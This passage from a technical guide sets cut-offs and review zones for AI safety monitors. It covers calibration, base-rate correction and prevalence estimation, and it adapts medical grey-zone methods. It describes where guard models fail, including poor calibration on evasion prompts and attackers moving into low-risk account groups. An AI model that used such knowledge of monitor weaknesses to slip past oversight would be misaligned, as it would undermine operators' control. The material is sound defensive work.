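*Temperature scaling* is a simpler version for monitors that already output probabilities. It divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, 99% becomes 91%. Because 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, this method can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct for a new base rate.

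*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled items by score, gives each benign item a 0 and each harmful item a 1, and averages neighbours wherever the sequence falls. For example, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The method can fit any rising curve but needs many more labels. It also gives a probability of exactly zero to everything below the lowest-scoring harmful item. With ten harmful items in the running example, the lowest would typically score about 1.5, uncomfortably close to the lower cut-off of 1.71.

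With any method, the hard part is getting enough labels near the lower cut-off. Where the probability of harm is 0.19%, 1,000 labelled items contain about two harmful ones.

### Correcting for a new base rate

To get enough harmful examples, developers usually calibrate a monitor on data where harm is far more common than in real traffic. The operator can correct for this by multiplying the odds of harm by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

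new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, so the old prior odds are 1. It gives an item a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9. In traffic where one item in 1,000 is harmful, the same item has odds of 9/999, or a probability of 0.9%. The running example's indeterminate zone, from 0.19% to 4.1%, becomes 65% to 97.7% on the monitor's original scale. An operator who applied the 0.19% and 4.1% cut-offs to uncorrected scores would block a large part of the legitimate traffic.

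Some monitors make this correction easy. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that scores how well each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explains a text. The difference between the scores is an estimated log likelihood ratio. They convert it to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, but an operator can substitute the real prior odds.

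If the new prevalence is unknown, the operator can estimate it from unlabelled traffic with an iterative method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. The operator starts with a guess, adjusts every item's probability to it, and takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. In the running example, starting from 50%, the first two rounds give 9.9% and 2.9%, and later rounds approach the true 0.1%. One day's scores would give an estimate of about 100 harmful items, with a standard error of about 20.

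That precision depends on knowing the shape of both score distributions. If the average benign score had drifted up by just 0.05, the method would estimate about 150 harmful items instead of 100. Both this method and the prior-odds correction assume that only the proportions of harmful and benign items have changed, not what each kind looks like. A wave of attacks can easily break this assumption, since attackers often use a new technique.

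### Estimating prevalence from an imperfect monitor

The share of items that a monitor flags is a poor estimate of prevalence. In the table at the start of this section, the monitor flags 483 items when 100 are harmful. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for the same problem in medical screening:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

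The formula subtracts the flags that benign items would produce and scales up the rest to allow for missed harm. If a monitor with 83% sensitivity and a 0.4% false-positive rate flags 0.4826% of items, the estimated share of harmful items is (0.4826 − 0.4)/(83 − 0.4), or 0.1%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate makes the prevalence estimate badly wrong. If the operator assumes a rate of 0.3%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.22%, more than twice the true value. If they assume 0.5%, it gives −0.02%, which is impossible. When 10% of items are harmful, the same two errors give estimates of 10.1% and 9.9%.

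Operators are unlikely to know the false-positive rate that well. If they test the monitor on 10,000 benign items and it flags 40, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.28% to 0.52%, so the prevalence could be anywhere between zero and 0.25%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take about 400,000 benign items.

Labelling the flagged items gives a better estimate. If 83 of the 483 flagged items turn out to be harmful and the monitor catches 83% of harmful items, there were about 100 harmful items in total. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but it requires accurate labels and a reliable estimate of sensitivity, which only audits of passed items can provide.

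The operator must also use the same unit throughout, such as a command or a session. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of an agent's harmless steps, and the alarms are independent, it will raise at least one on 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. Prevalence changes with the unit too. If an attack takes one harmful command in a session of 200, the whole session is harmful, but only 0.5% of its commands are.

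### How well current monitors are calibrated

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. For several models, most predictions had a stated confidence above 90%. Calibration was worse on prompts written to evade safeguards. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

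Newer models are only somewhat better. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, whose average errors ranged from 8.75% for their own to 25.8% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models. Errors varied more between datasets than between most models. That Granite Guardian model had an error of 3% on one set of replies and 65% on a set of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. A guard model that is well calibrated on a public benchmark can therefore be badly wrong on an operator's own traffic.

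Probes have similar problems. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes and were especially poorly calibrated on two of the six test datasets. Most of the language models they compared were also poorly calibrated. Because half of the test items were high-stakes, the same probes would probably overestimate the stakes on real traffic, where such items are rarer.

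Recalibration can help a lot when the scores contain enough information. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), recalibrating with a single temperature reduced the error of a verdict-only guard model from 4.3% to 1.5%. A second guard model, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 99.8% of items almost exactly zero or one. Recalibration cannot recover distinctions missing from the scores, and this model lost about 90% of its sensitivity when the researchers limited false positives to 1%.

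Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for replies. For prompts they preferred *contextual calibration*, which needs no labelled data. It measures how far a model leans towards one label when the input has no content, then corrects for that. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording cut their calibration error by 35% to 40%.

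Poor calibration can put too many cases in the indeterminate zone. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model that decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. The version without calibration training was accurate on the cases it decided, but it would have sent most cases to a reviewer.

None of these errors is small compared with the thresholds in the running example. An average error of 8.75% is more than twice the upper threshold of 4.1%. The measure averages over all predictions, so even a monitor with an average error of 1% could be wrong by a factor of five at 0.19%. An operator therefore has to check calibration near the cut-offs.

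### When accuracy depends on the mix of cases

The calculations so far treat a monitor's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. In medicine, they change with the patients tested, which researchers call the *spectrum effect*.

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of test accuracy from 552 meta-analyses. In a smaller study of 23 meta-analyses, Leeflang and colleagues had found that specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common. Murad and colleagues confirmed this and also found that sensitivity tended to be higher. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence in the same meta-analysis, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a case and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy person. By those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity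 at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence often stands in for severity, so it need not cause these changes itself. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the dividing line. A specialist clinic sees sicker patients, whose disease is easier to detect. Its patients without the disease also have more symptoms than healthy people, so tests are more likely to flag them wrongly. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates this by moving a population's average along a scale while keeping the dividing line fixed. Likelihood ratios changed by as much as tenfold. This is a problem for the prior-odds correction, which treats the likelihood ratio as constant.

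Test sets for monitors can create a more extreme version of the same effect. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, then dropped those rated 4 to 7 and those with uncertain ratings. They balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. Dropping the middle ratings probably inflates sensitivity and specificity. Balancing leaves those two unchanged but inflates the predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe had a sensitivity of 43%, so 98% of its flags on the test set were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

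A few difficult items can account for a large share of the benign items that a monitor blocks. Suppose that 1% of the benign traffic in the running example consists of borderline requests, such as security researchers' questions about malware, with an average score of 1.5 instead of 0. These 999 items would make up about a quarter of the benign items blocked. Testing the monitor without such requests would not reveal these errors.

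The balance of a test set can also mislead operators about which items to escalate. McKenzie and colleagues describe a rule that escalates the items closest to the median score. The rule suits a set in which half the items are high-stakes, because the median falls where the two groups' scores overlap. In the running example, the median score is almost exactly 0, where only about one item in 90,000 is harmful. Escalating the middle 10% would mean 10,000 reviews a day, and reviewers would see a harmful item about once every nine days. McKenzie and colleagues warn against using this rule in a deployed system.

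Benign traffic can also shift. Gao set cut-offs for monitors of an AI agent on one group of tasks and tested them on another. The agent made up to ten attempts at each task, and Gao counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor. Cut-offs meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. For the 18.7% result, Gao calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the two groups were alike.

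### How doctors adjust a cut-off to the patient's risk

Doctors can use different cut-offs for patients with different prior risks. The best-studied example is the D-dimer test for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down clots. A low level makes a clot unlikely. Patients with a high level get a chest scan, which exposes them to radiation. According to The Bottom Line's *PEG-eD*, most hospitals by default rule out a clot in low-risk patients only if the level is below 500 nanograms per millilitre.

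The PEGeD study (Kearon et al., 2019, *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability*) doubled that cut-off for low-risk patients. Doctors first judged each outpatient's risk from symptoms and history. They ruled out a clot without a scan if the d-dimer level was below 1,000 in a low-risk patient or below 500 in a moderate-risk one. High-risk patients went straight to a scan.

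Of 2,017 patients, 1,325 had a low or moderate risk and a D-dimer level below their cut-off, and none of them developed a clot within three months. The rule sent 34.3% of all patients for a scan. The researchers calculated that using a cut-off of 500 for low-risk patients only, and scanning everyone else, would have sent 51.9%.

The evidence for the higher cut-off is weaker than the headline result suggests, because the change made a difference only for the 315 low-risk patients with levels between 500 and 999. None of them had a clot, but in a group that size the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Only 40 moderate-risk patients had a level below 500, so the study provides little evidence about them.

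The Dutch YEARS study of 2017 used a simpler rule with 3,465 patients. Doctors checked whether patients had signs of a clot in the leg, whether they were coughing up blood, and whether a pulmonary embolism was the most likely diagnosis. The cut-off was 1,000 for patients with none of these and 500 for those with at least one. Of the 2,946 patients whom doctors sent home untreated after ruling out a clot, 18 (0.61%) had one in the following three months. The rule spared 48% of patients a scan, compared with an estimated 34% under the older rule. Neither study had a control group, so each calculated the reduction in scans from its own patients' results.

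Age-adjusted cut-offs look similar but have a different justification. REBEL EM's *PEGeD Study* explains that for patients over 50, doctors can set the cut-off at 10 times the patient's age, or 700 at age 70. D-dimer rises with age even in people without clots, so this adjustment corrects for higher benign scores, not a lower prior risk. An operator might need both kinds of adjustment. For example, a cybersecurity company's customers may rarely intend harm but still get high scores because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

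### Separate cut-offs for users, tools or domains

An operator could similarly set separate cut-offs for new and established accounts, or for different tools or subjects. Suppose half of the traffic in the running example comes from new accounts, which send 90 of the 100 harmful items. The best cut-offs would then be 1.51 and 2.55 for new accounts and 2.25 and 3.28 for established ones. The daily cost would fall by 11%, from 25,000 to about 22,200, with fewer reviews and slightly less harm let through.

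This requires a good estimate of prevalence in each group, and prevalence is hard to estimate even for the traffic as a whole. The monitor's accuracy can also differ between groups. In Gao's study, a monitor that read only the visible text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging tool Slack, though the Slack figure comes from only two false alarms. Gao also shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases to set a cut-off with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Each group would need its own 59 cases, and far more for a lower limit such as 0.3%.

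The groups should also be based on information the monitor does not already use. If the monitor already reads the account's history, adjusting for the account's age counts some of the same evidence twice. The D-dimer rules largely avoid this because the laboratory measures D-dimer without considering the patient's symptoms.

An adjusted rule needs testing as a whole, even when each part seems sound. The emergency medicine podcast SGEM (2020) judged a version of YEARS for pregnant patients not ready for general use until other researchers had validated it. Adjusting cut-offs by group is harder for monitors because attackers, unlike patients, can move into a low-risk group, for example by buying or stealing an established account. More generous cut-offs for established accounts also make them more valuable to attackers.

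Separate cut-offs also distribute the errors unequally. In the example, after review, the system would wrongly block 0.83% of benign items from new accounts and 0.11% of those from established ones. An honest new user would be more than seven times as likely as an honest established user to have a benign item blocked, because of what other new users do. With common cut-offs, the rate would be 0.5% for both groups.

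Using the same cut-offs for new and established accounts also creates another inequality. About 26% of the blocked items from new accounts would be harmful, but only 4% of those from established accounts. When base rates differ, no imperfect monitor can equalise sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the positive predictive value across groups at once. The operator has to decide which inequality is easier to justify.

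The medical comparison offers limited help with that decision, because a patient with a higher prior risk is scanned for their own benefit, whereas blocking a user's request burdens that user mainly to protect others. This makes cut-offs by tool or domain easier to defend than cut-offs by type of person. A stricter rule for commands that delete files applies to everyone who runs them, and it can reflect the greater harm from a miss as well as the prevalence. A user's own confirmed violations are also a reasonable basis for a stricter rule, provided the user can appeal and the rule eventually lapses. Cut-offs by country or language are much harder to justify, because they penalise people for a trait they usually cannot change rather than for anything they have done.

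If the operator measures each group's prevalence by counting the harmful items it catches, adjusting the cut-offs to that prevalence will also widen the measured gap between groups, even if behaviour stays the same. Stricter cut-offs will catch more harm in the group that already looks risky, and more lenient ones will catch less in the other. To avoid this, the operator has to correct each group's count for the share of harm that the cut-offs miss.

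## Three medical methods for drawing an indeterminate zone

Cost-based thresholds require somebody to state how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Medical researchers have developed three methods for placing two cut-offs without that comparison. Landsheer, who compared all three in 2018, knew of no other methods that define a range of uncertain scores. Only one of them, Coste and Pouchot's grey zone, takes prevalence into account, which matters a lot when harm is rare.

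### Greiner's two-graph ROC

Greiner (1995), in *A modified ROC analysis for the selection of cutoff values*, drew two graphs over the range of test scores, one showing the sensitivity at each possible cut-off and the other the specificity. An ordinary ROC curve doesn't show the scores. Greiner tried the method on an antibody test for the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, using blood samples from 50 infected dogs and 44 controls.

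The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity, by convention 95% or 90% for both.
2. Set the lower cut-off at the highest score where the sensitivity still meets its target. With a target of 95%, 5% of harmful items score below it.
3. Set the upper cut-off at the lowest score where the specificity meets its target. With a target of 95%, 5% of benign items score above it.
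4. Escalate everything in between.

The sensitivity target sets the lower cut-off because it limits how much harm passes. The targets are easy to assign to the wrong cut-offs. *TG.ROC*, a function for the statistical language R, calculates both cut-offs and plots the two graphs.

If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and d, the cut-offs are

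lower = d − z(sensitivity)

upper = z(specificity)

z(95%) is 1.645, the point below which 95% of a standard normal distribution lies. The zone's width is z(sensitivity) + z(specificity) − d, so it shrinks as the monitor separates the groups better.

In the running example, d is 3, and targets of 95% give cut-offs of 1.36 and 1.64. The system blocks 91 harmful items and about 5,000 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked items are harmful. It escalates about 3,770 items, of which only four are harmful. An item at the upper cut-off has a 0.15% chance of being harmful, which is below the cost-based rule's lower threshold of 0.19%, so that rule would pass the item without review.

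With targets of 90%, the lower cut-off would be 1.72 and the upper one 1.28, so they cross and leave no zone. Sensitivity and specificity are both 93.3% at a score of 1.5, and the cut-offs cross whenever the same target is used for both and is below that figure. For such strong tests, Greiner advises treating the zone as empty and using a single cut-off. The alternative is to swap the two values. In the running example, this would send about 5,710 items to the reviewer, more than the stricter 95% targets do.

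Weak tests have the opposite problem: the zone is too large. If the means in the running example were only 1 point apart, 95% targets would escalate 69% of all traffic. In a doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, Shinkins applied the method to three blood tests for serious bacterial infection in children. The areas under their ROC curves were only 0.63 to 0.70. Even with 90% targets, between 55% and 64% of the children fell in the zone.

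Shinkins also objects to using the same targets everywhere. In the hospital unit that supplied the data, 45% of the children had a serious infection, so a positive result from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would mean an 88% chance of infection. In British general practice, fewer than 2% of such children have a serious infection, and the same result would mean a chance of at most 16%.

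The problem is the conventional targets more than the procedure. An operator who chose a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.7% for the running example would get almost exactly the cost-based cut-offs of 1.71 and 2.75. But the method doesn't supply those two targets, and the operator would have to know the costs and the prevalence to find them.

### Coste and Pouchot's grey zone

The method in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* starts from what a decision should mean once the system has made it. The operator proceeds as follows:

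1. Estimate the pre-test probability, which for a monitor is the prevalence.
2. Choose the share of blocked items that must be harmful, and the largest tolerable share of passed items that may be harmful.
3. Convert each of these post-test probabilities into a required likelihood ratio.
4. Set the upper cut-off at the lowest score that reaches the required positive likelihood ratio, and the lower cut-off at the highest score that stays within the negative one.

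The third step rearranges Bayes' theorem:

required likelihood ratio = post-test odds / pre-test odds

For the last step, the operator calculates two ratios at every possible cut-off:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

These ratios describe all scores above or below a cut-off, so they differ from the likelihood ratio of a single score, such as the 90 for a score of 3 in the running example.

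Coste and Pouchot illustrated the method with a blood test for iron deficiency in children, assuming that 10% of children were deficient. They allowed only a 0.1% chance of deficiency after a negative result, because missing a deficient child has severe consequences. They accepted a 70% chance of deficiency as enough for a positive result, because treating a healthy child has few side effects. These choices require a positive likelihood ratio of at least 21 and a negative likelihood ratio of at most 0.009. In data from 210 children, Landsheer found that 88% fell in the resulting indeterminate zone. Two-graph ROC with targets of 95% left 72% undecided.

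Doctors use similar reasoning to decide who needs a more expensive test. Biswas's *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* describes a proposed rule for narrowed heart arteries. Cardiologists can take a simple pressure measurement, or a better-established one that requires giving the patient a drug. Under the rule, they treat if the simple measurement is 0.85 or less and hold off if it is 0.94 or more. If it falls in between, they give the drug and take the second measurement. The proposers chose these limits so that cardiologists would rely on the simple measurement alone only when its result leaves little doubt.

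In the running example, suppose the operator wants 90% of blocked items to be harmful and accepts one miss per 10,000 passed items. The pre-test odds are 1 to 999, so the required positive likelihood ratio is 9 × 999, or 8,991, and the required negative likelihood ratio is 999/9,999, or about 0.1. The pass cut-off is then about 1.69 and the block cut-off about 4.22. The system blocks 11 harmful items and one benign one, and passes 10 harmful ones. It escalates about 4,600 items, including 79 of the 100 harmful ones.

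The reviewer now decides most of the harmful cases, and the two targets don't measure how accurate those decisions are. In the running example, the reviewer releases 16 of those 79 harmful items and blocks about 227 benign ones. When these decisions are counted, the system lets through 2.5 harmful items per 10,000 instead of one, and only 25% of everything it blocks is harmful. An operator who promises users that 90% of blocks are correct has to say whether the promise includes blocks made after review. Shinkins proves that the targets in two-graph ROC similarly hold for the whole population only if nobody falls in the zone or the follow-up test is perfect.

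Sometimes the grey-zone method has no solution. For the children's infection tests, Shinkins set targets of a 90% chance of infection after a positive result and a 10% chance after a negative one. None of the three tests had a cut-off that met the second target. The lowest chance of infection after a negative result was 22% to 34%, depending on the test, so the method ruled nobody out and left 83% to 93% of the children in the grey zone. Two-graph ROC nearly always finds its cut-offs because each target concerns only one kind of error. Any test can reach 90% sensitivity if specificity is allowed to fall far enough. The grey-zone method instead requires a likelihood ratio, which depends on both sensitivity and specificity, and a weak test may never reach the required value.

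Researchers who run into this problem sometimes change the method but keep the name. Shinkins describes a study of elderly patients in which the researchers planned to use likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1, could not reach them, and used 95% sensitivity and specificity instead. *Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation*, a study of heart surgery patients, also calls its middle range a grey zone but sets both limits by error rates of 5%. That zone held 49% of the patients. Anyone copying a published "grey zone" should therefore check which measures the researchers used to set its limits.

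### Landsheer's uncertain interval

The two older methods define the scores that are good enough for a decision and leave the rest undecided. Landsheer (2016), in *Interval of Uncertainty*, did the reverse and looked for the scores that are least useful:

1. Find the score at which the two distributions cross, each drawn with the same total area.
2. Treat that score as a cut-off, and consider only the items in a narrow interval around it.
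3. Calculate the sensitivity and specificity among those items alone.
4. Widen the interval on both sides until both figures reach a chosen limit, by default 55%.

Sensitivity and specificity of 50% would be no better than tossing a coin. At 55%, the cut-off puts 1.22 harmful items on the correct side for each one on the wrong side, and the same ratio holds for benign items. Landsheer describes the 55% default as a rule of thumb. A higher limit gives a wider interval.

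With the two normal curves of the running example, the crossing point is 1.5 and the interval runs from 1.37 to 1.63. This happens to be almost the same as the two-graph zone for 95% targets, and it has the same fault. The system blocks about 5,100 benign items to stop 91 harmful ones, and only three or four of the roughly 3,480 items it escalates are harmful.

The difficulty is that a score can be "uncertain" in this sense even when the item is almost certainly benign. At the crossing point the score provides no information, so the probability of harm equals the base rate. That probability is 50% if half of all items are harmful, but in the running example it is 0.1%, so an operator who sees a score of 1.5 can be 99.9% sure that the item is benign.

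An item that scores 3.8 has an even chance of being harmful, but 79 of the 100 harmful items score below that. If the interval were moved to 3.8, the system would pass most of those 79 without a review. Centring the zone on even odds is right only when the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

Landsheer's simulations included a test with the same two curves as the running example. The average interval ran from about 1.3 to 1.7. With samples of 1,000 people, the procedure found no interval in 12% of samples when half the people were ill, and in 25% when a tenth were. A random sample of 1,000 items from the running example would contain about one harmful item, which is far too few to locate a crossing point.

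### The comparison on muscular dystrophy carriers

Landsheer's 2018 comparison used data on 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease that women can carry without being ill. The score was the blood level of the enzyme creatine kinase, which gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Landsheer fitted normal curves to the transformed levels and calculated the results each method should give.

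| Method | Left undecided | Accuracy for the rest | Correct decisions, share of all patients | Wrong decisions, share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 0% | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Two-graph ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% | 5% |
| Grey zone | 42% | 89% | 51% | 7% |
| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% | 12% |

Landsheer calls the share of correct decisions among all patients the *yield*, and counts the uncertain interval's high yield in its favour. But wrong decisions don't reduce the yield, so deciding more cases never lowers it, and the single cut-off has a higher yield than all three methods. For every 100 patients, the uncertain interval decides 22 more than the grey zone, about 17 correctly and 5 wrongly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a further test.

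The ranking also depends on the settings. Landsheer used targets of 95% for two-graph ROC, post-test probabilities of 95% and 5% for the grey zone, and a limit of 60% for the uncertain interval. These settings are not equally strict, and other choices would have changed the size of each zone.

In an earlier comparison on 380 prostate cancer patients, accuracy rose with the number of patients left undecided, whichever method drew the zone. Landsheer used a statistical model's predictions of whether the cancer had spread through the capsule around the prostate. Two-graph ROC with targets of 90% left 120 patients undecided and classified about 85% of the rest correctly. The uncertain interval left 143 undecided and classified about 87% correctly, and two-graph ROC with targets of 95% left 200 undecided and classified about 89% correctly. Landsheer, who invented the uncertain interval, concluded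 that the methods seemed to differ on these data only in how strict their settings were.

### Why the methods miss their own targets

Two-graph ROC does not guarantee its chosen sensitivity and specificity when users ignore results inside the zone, although Greiner and colleagues claimed that it does. In Landsheer's figures for the muscular dystrophy data, 5% of non-carriers scored above the upper cut-off, as intended, but 65% fell in the zone, so only 35% received a decision. Of those decisions, 5 out of every 35, or 14%, were wrong, which makes the specificity 86% instead of 95%. Among carriers, 31% fell in the zone and 5 out of every 69 decisions were wrong, so the sensitivity was 93%.

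Sensitivity and specificity fall further short of their targets as the indeterminate zone widens. In a simulation with means 1 point apart, targets of 90% gave a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% among people who received a decision. In the running example, where the 95% targets leave few items undecided, both figures are 94.8%.

The grey zone also missed its targets in Landsheer's comparison. Among patients who received a decision, the chance of being a carrier was 90% after a positive result and 7% after a negative one, while the targets were 95% and 5%. This failure has a different cause, and an operator can avoid it. Landsheer converted the two required likelihood ratios into a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity and read the cut-offs from those, reasoning that the conversion makes little difference. But a positive likelihood ratio depends on the sensitivity and specificity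 at the same cut-off, and the conversion combines the specificity at the upper cut-off with the much higher sensitivity at the lower one.

The shortcut makes a large difference when harm is rare. In the running example it requires a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%, which gives an upper cut-off of 3.72 instead of 4.22. Only 70% of the items above 3.72 are harmful, so the method misses its 90% target. If the operator sets the upper cut-off directly from the likelihood ratios, exactly 90% of the items above it are harmful. Leaving other items undecided cannot change that figure, because it is a proportion of the blocked items only. On the muscular dystrophy data, this stricter method would have left more than 42% of patients undecided.

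### The average over a zone and the probability at its edge

A grey zone can meet its target even if some blocked items are less than 90% likely to be harmful, because the target applies to all blocked items taken together. Items with very high scores are almost certainly harmful, and they offset weaker cases near the cut-off. At the cut-off of 4.22, the chance of harm is about 78%. It reaches 90% only at a score of 4.53, and nearly half of the items that the monitor blocks outright score lower than that.

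Cost-based thresholds instead fix the probability of harm for an item exactly at the cut-off, and the average follows from that.

| Rule | Harmful share of passed items | Chance of harm at the lower cut-off | Chance of harm at the upper cut-off | Harmful share of blocked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph ROC, 95% targets | 0.005% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| Uncertain interval | 0.006% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 1.8% |
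| Grey zone | 0.010% | 0.18% | 78% | 90% |
| Cost-based | 0.010% | 0.19% | 4.1% | 17% |

The shares count only items that the monitor passes or blocks itself, before any review. The grey zone and the cost-based rule nearly agree at the lower cut-off, because one miss per 10,000 passed items happens to be close to the rate these costs justify. They differ widely at the upper cut-off. With this reviewer, the costs justify blocking when only 17% of the blocked items are harmful, far below the 90% target, which sounds like a minimum standard of fairness.

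The probability at the edge is a better guide to a decision than the average, because moving a cut-off slightly affects only the items next to it. If the operator raises the lower cut-off a little above 1.69, the items that newly pass have a 0.18% chance of being harmful, or about one in 560. The average of one in 10,000 comes mostly from items with much lower scores, which pass either way.

An average can also change for reasons unrelated to the doubtful items. Suppose the operator adds 100,000 obviously harmless items a day, such as automated status checks that all score below zero. They increase the passed traffic, so the same target of one miss per 10,000 allows twice as many misses. The grey-zone method would raise the lower cut-off from 1.69 to 2.15, and the number of harmful items passed without review would rise from 10 to 20, even though an item with a score of 2 is as dangerous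 as before. The cost-based cut-offs would not change, provided the operator recalculated the probability of harm at each score.

An operator who wants the promise to hold for every item can apply the same two probabilities at the cut-offs themselves. If no passed item may have more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, the lower cut-off falls to 0.73. With the upper cut-off at 4.53, the reviewer would receive about 23,300 items a day instead of 4,600.

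Averages are easier to check, though. Staff can check that 90% of blocked items are harmful by labelling a random sample of them. To check the probability of harm at the cut-off, they need many labels for items with scores close to it, or a calibration curve they trust. Averages also suit commitments about a whole class of decisions, such as a published figure for the share of automatic suspensions that were correct.

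Items inside the zone differ too, although all three methods treat them alike. Unbound Medicine's *ODDS-LIKELIHOOD RATIOS* gives figures for ferritin, a blood protein that indicates the body's iron stores. A level of 15 to 24 micrograms per litre multiplies the odds of iron-deficiency anaemia by 8.83, while a level of 45 to 99 roughly halves them. A zone from 15 to 99 would give both the same label. The grey zone in the running example covers items with a 0.18% to 78% chance of harm, so the operator should at least send the reviewer the highest-scoring items first.

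### Which method suits which aim

Two-graph ROC is useful before deployment, when nobody knows the prevalence of harm. It shows how much traffic a monitor would leave undecided at a given accuracy, so an operator can compare candidate monitors on the same test set. It also suits a commitment to legitimate users as a group, such as automatically blocking no more than one benign item in 1,000. The conventional accuracy targets of 90% or 95% are unusable for live traffic with rare harm, because almost everything the system blocked would be benign.

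The grey zone is the best of the three methods when harm is rare, because it accounts for prevalence. It suits an operator who must meet a stated error rate among blocked or passed items. *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease*, a study of 376 children with the disease and 695 without it, argues that a middle zone is needed for both predictive values to exceed 90% over a broad range of prevalence.

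But its lower cut-off can become meaningless when harm is very rare. If only 10 of the 100,000 items were harmful, an operator could pass everything and still miss no more than one harmful item per 10,000 passed. The operator therefore has to set the tolerated share of harm among passed items well below the prevalence, for example at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to the target in the running example.

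The upper cut-off is hard to estimate from data because only about one benign item in 80,000 scores above 4.22. In a sample of 10,000 benign items, the highest score would typically be about 3.8. With no benign items above it, that score would appear to meet the required likelihood ratio, although only about 75% of the items above 3.8 in real traffic are harmful. Shinkins had a related problem with the children's infection tests, where sparse data at the extremes made the curves so uneven that one crossed the required likelihood ratio twice. An operator with few labels has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution or accept a less ambitious target.

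The uncertain interval is useful where harmful and benign items are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally bad. These conditions may hold in a balanced test set but hardly ever hold in live traffic, so the interval should not determine what the system blocks when harm is rare. A developer can still use it to find the scores at which the monitor adds no information, and then collect more training examples like the items that receive those scores.

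People who act on test results may prefer clear decision thresholds to a range of uninformative scores. Shinkins surveyed 202 British general practitioners about a test for suspected appendicitis, and 74% found two thresholds, one for ruling the disease out and one for ruling it in, more helpful than a single cut-off. Of the 150 who compared those two thresholds with a narrower range of uninformative results, 78% preferred the thresholds. The survey measured only preferences, so it cannot show whether either format leads to better decisions.

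None of the three methods accounts for the cost of a review or the reviewer's accuracy. Shinkins notes the missing review cost in two-graph ROC and the grey zone. Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes note the same omission in a 2019 method that defines a "neutral zone" with a two-stage statistical model. They also suspect that the model may fit its example data too closely. In the running example, the grey zone sends the reviewer 79 harmful items whether the reviewer catches 80% of them or 40%. An operator should therefore work out how many harmful items the reviewer would release before using any of these methods.

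## Selective classification: models that abstain

Machine-learning researchers have their own version of the indeterminate zone. A *selective classifier* is a model that can decline to label an item and leave it to somebody else. Researchers call this abstaining, rejecting or deferring, and for a monitor it means escalating. Their methods supplement the medical ones with guarantees that allow for small samples and ways to learn from data which cases a reviewer judges better than the model.

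### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the model behind it, which assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of t to abstaining. The classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss of its best guess is more than t.

If an item has probability p of being harmful, the best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A model that accepts an error probability of up to t therefore passes items with p below t, blocks items with p above 1 − t and escalates the rest. These thresholds equal the cost-based thresholds for a perfect reviewer, r/M and (F − r)/F, when a miss (M) and a false block (F) each cost 1 and a review (r) costs t.

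If t is 0.5 or more, the zone disappears, because even a coin toss costs no more than abstaining.

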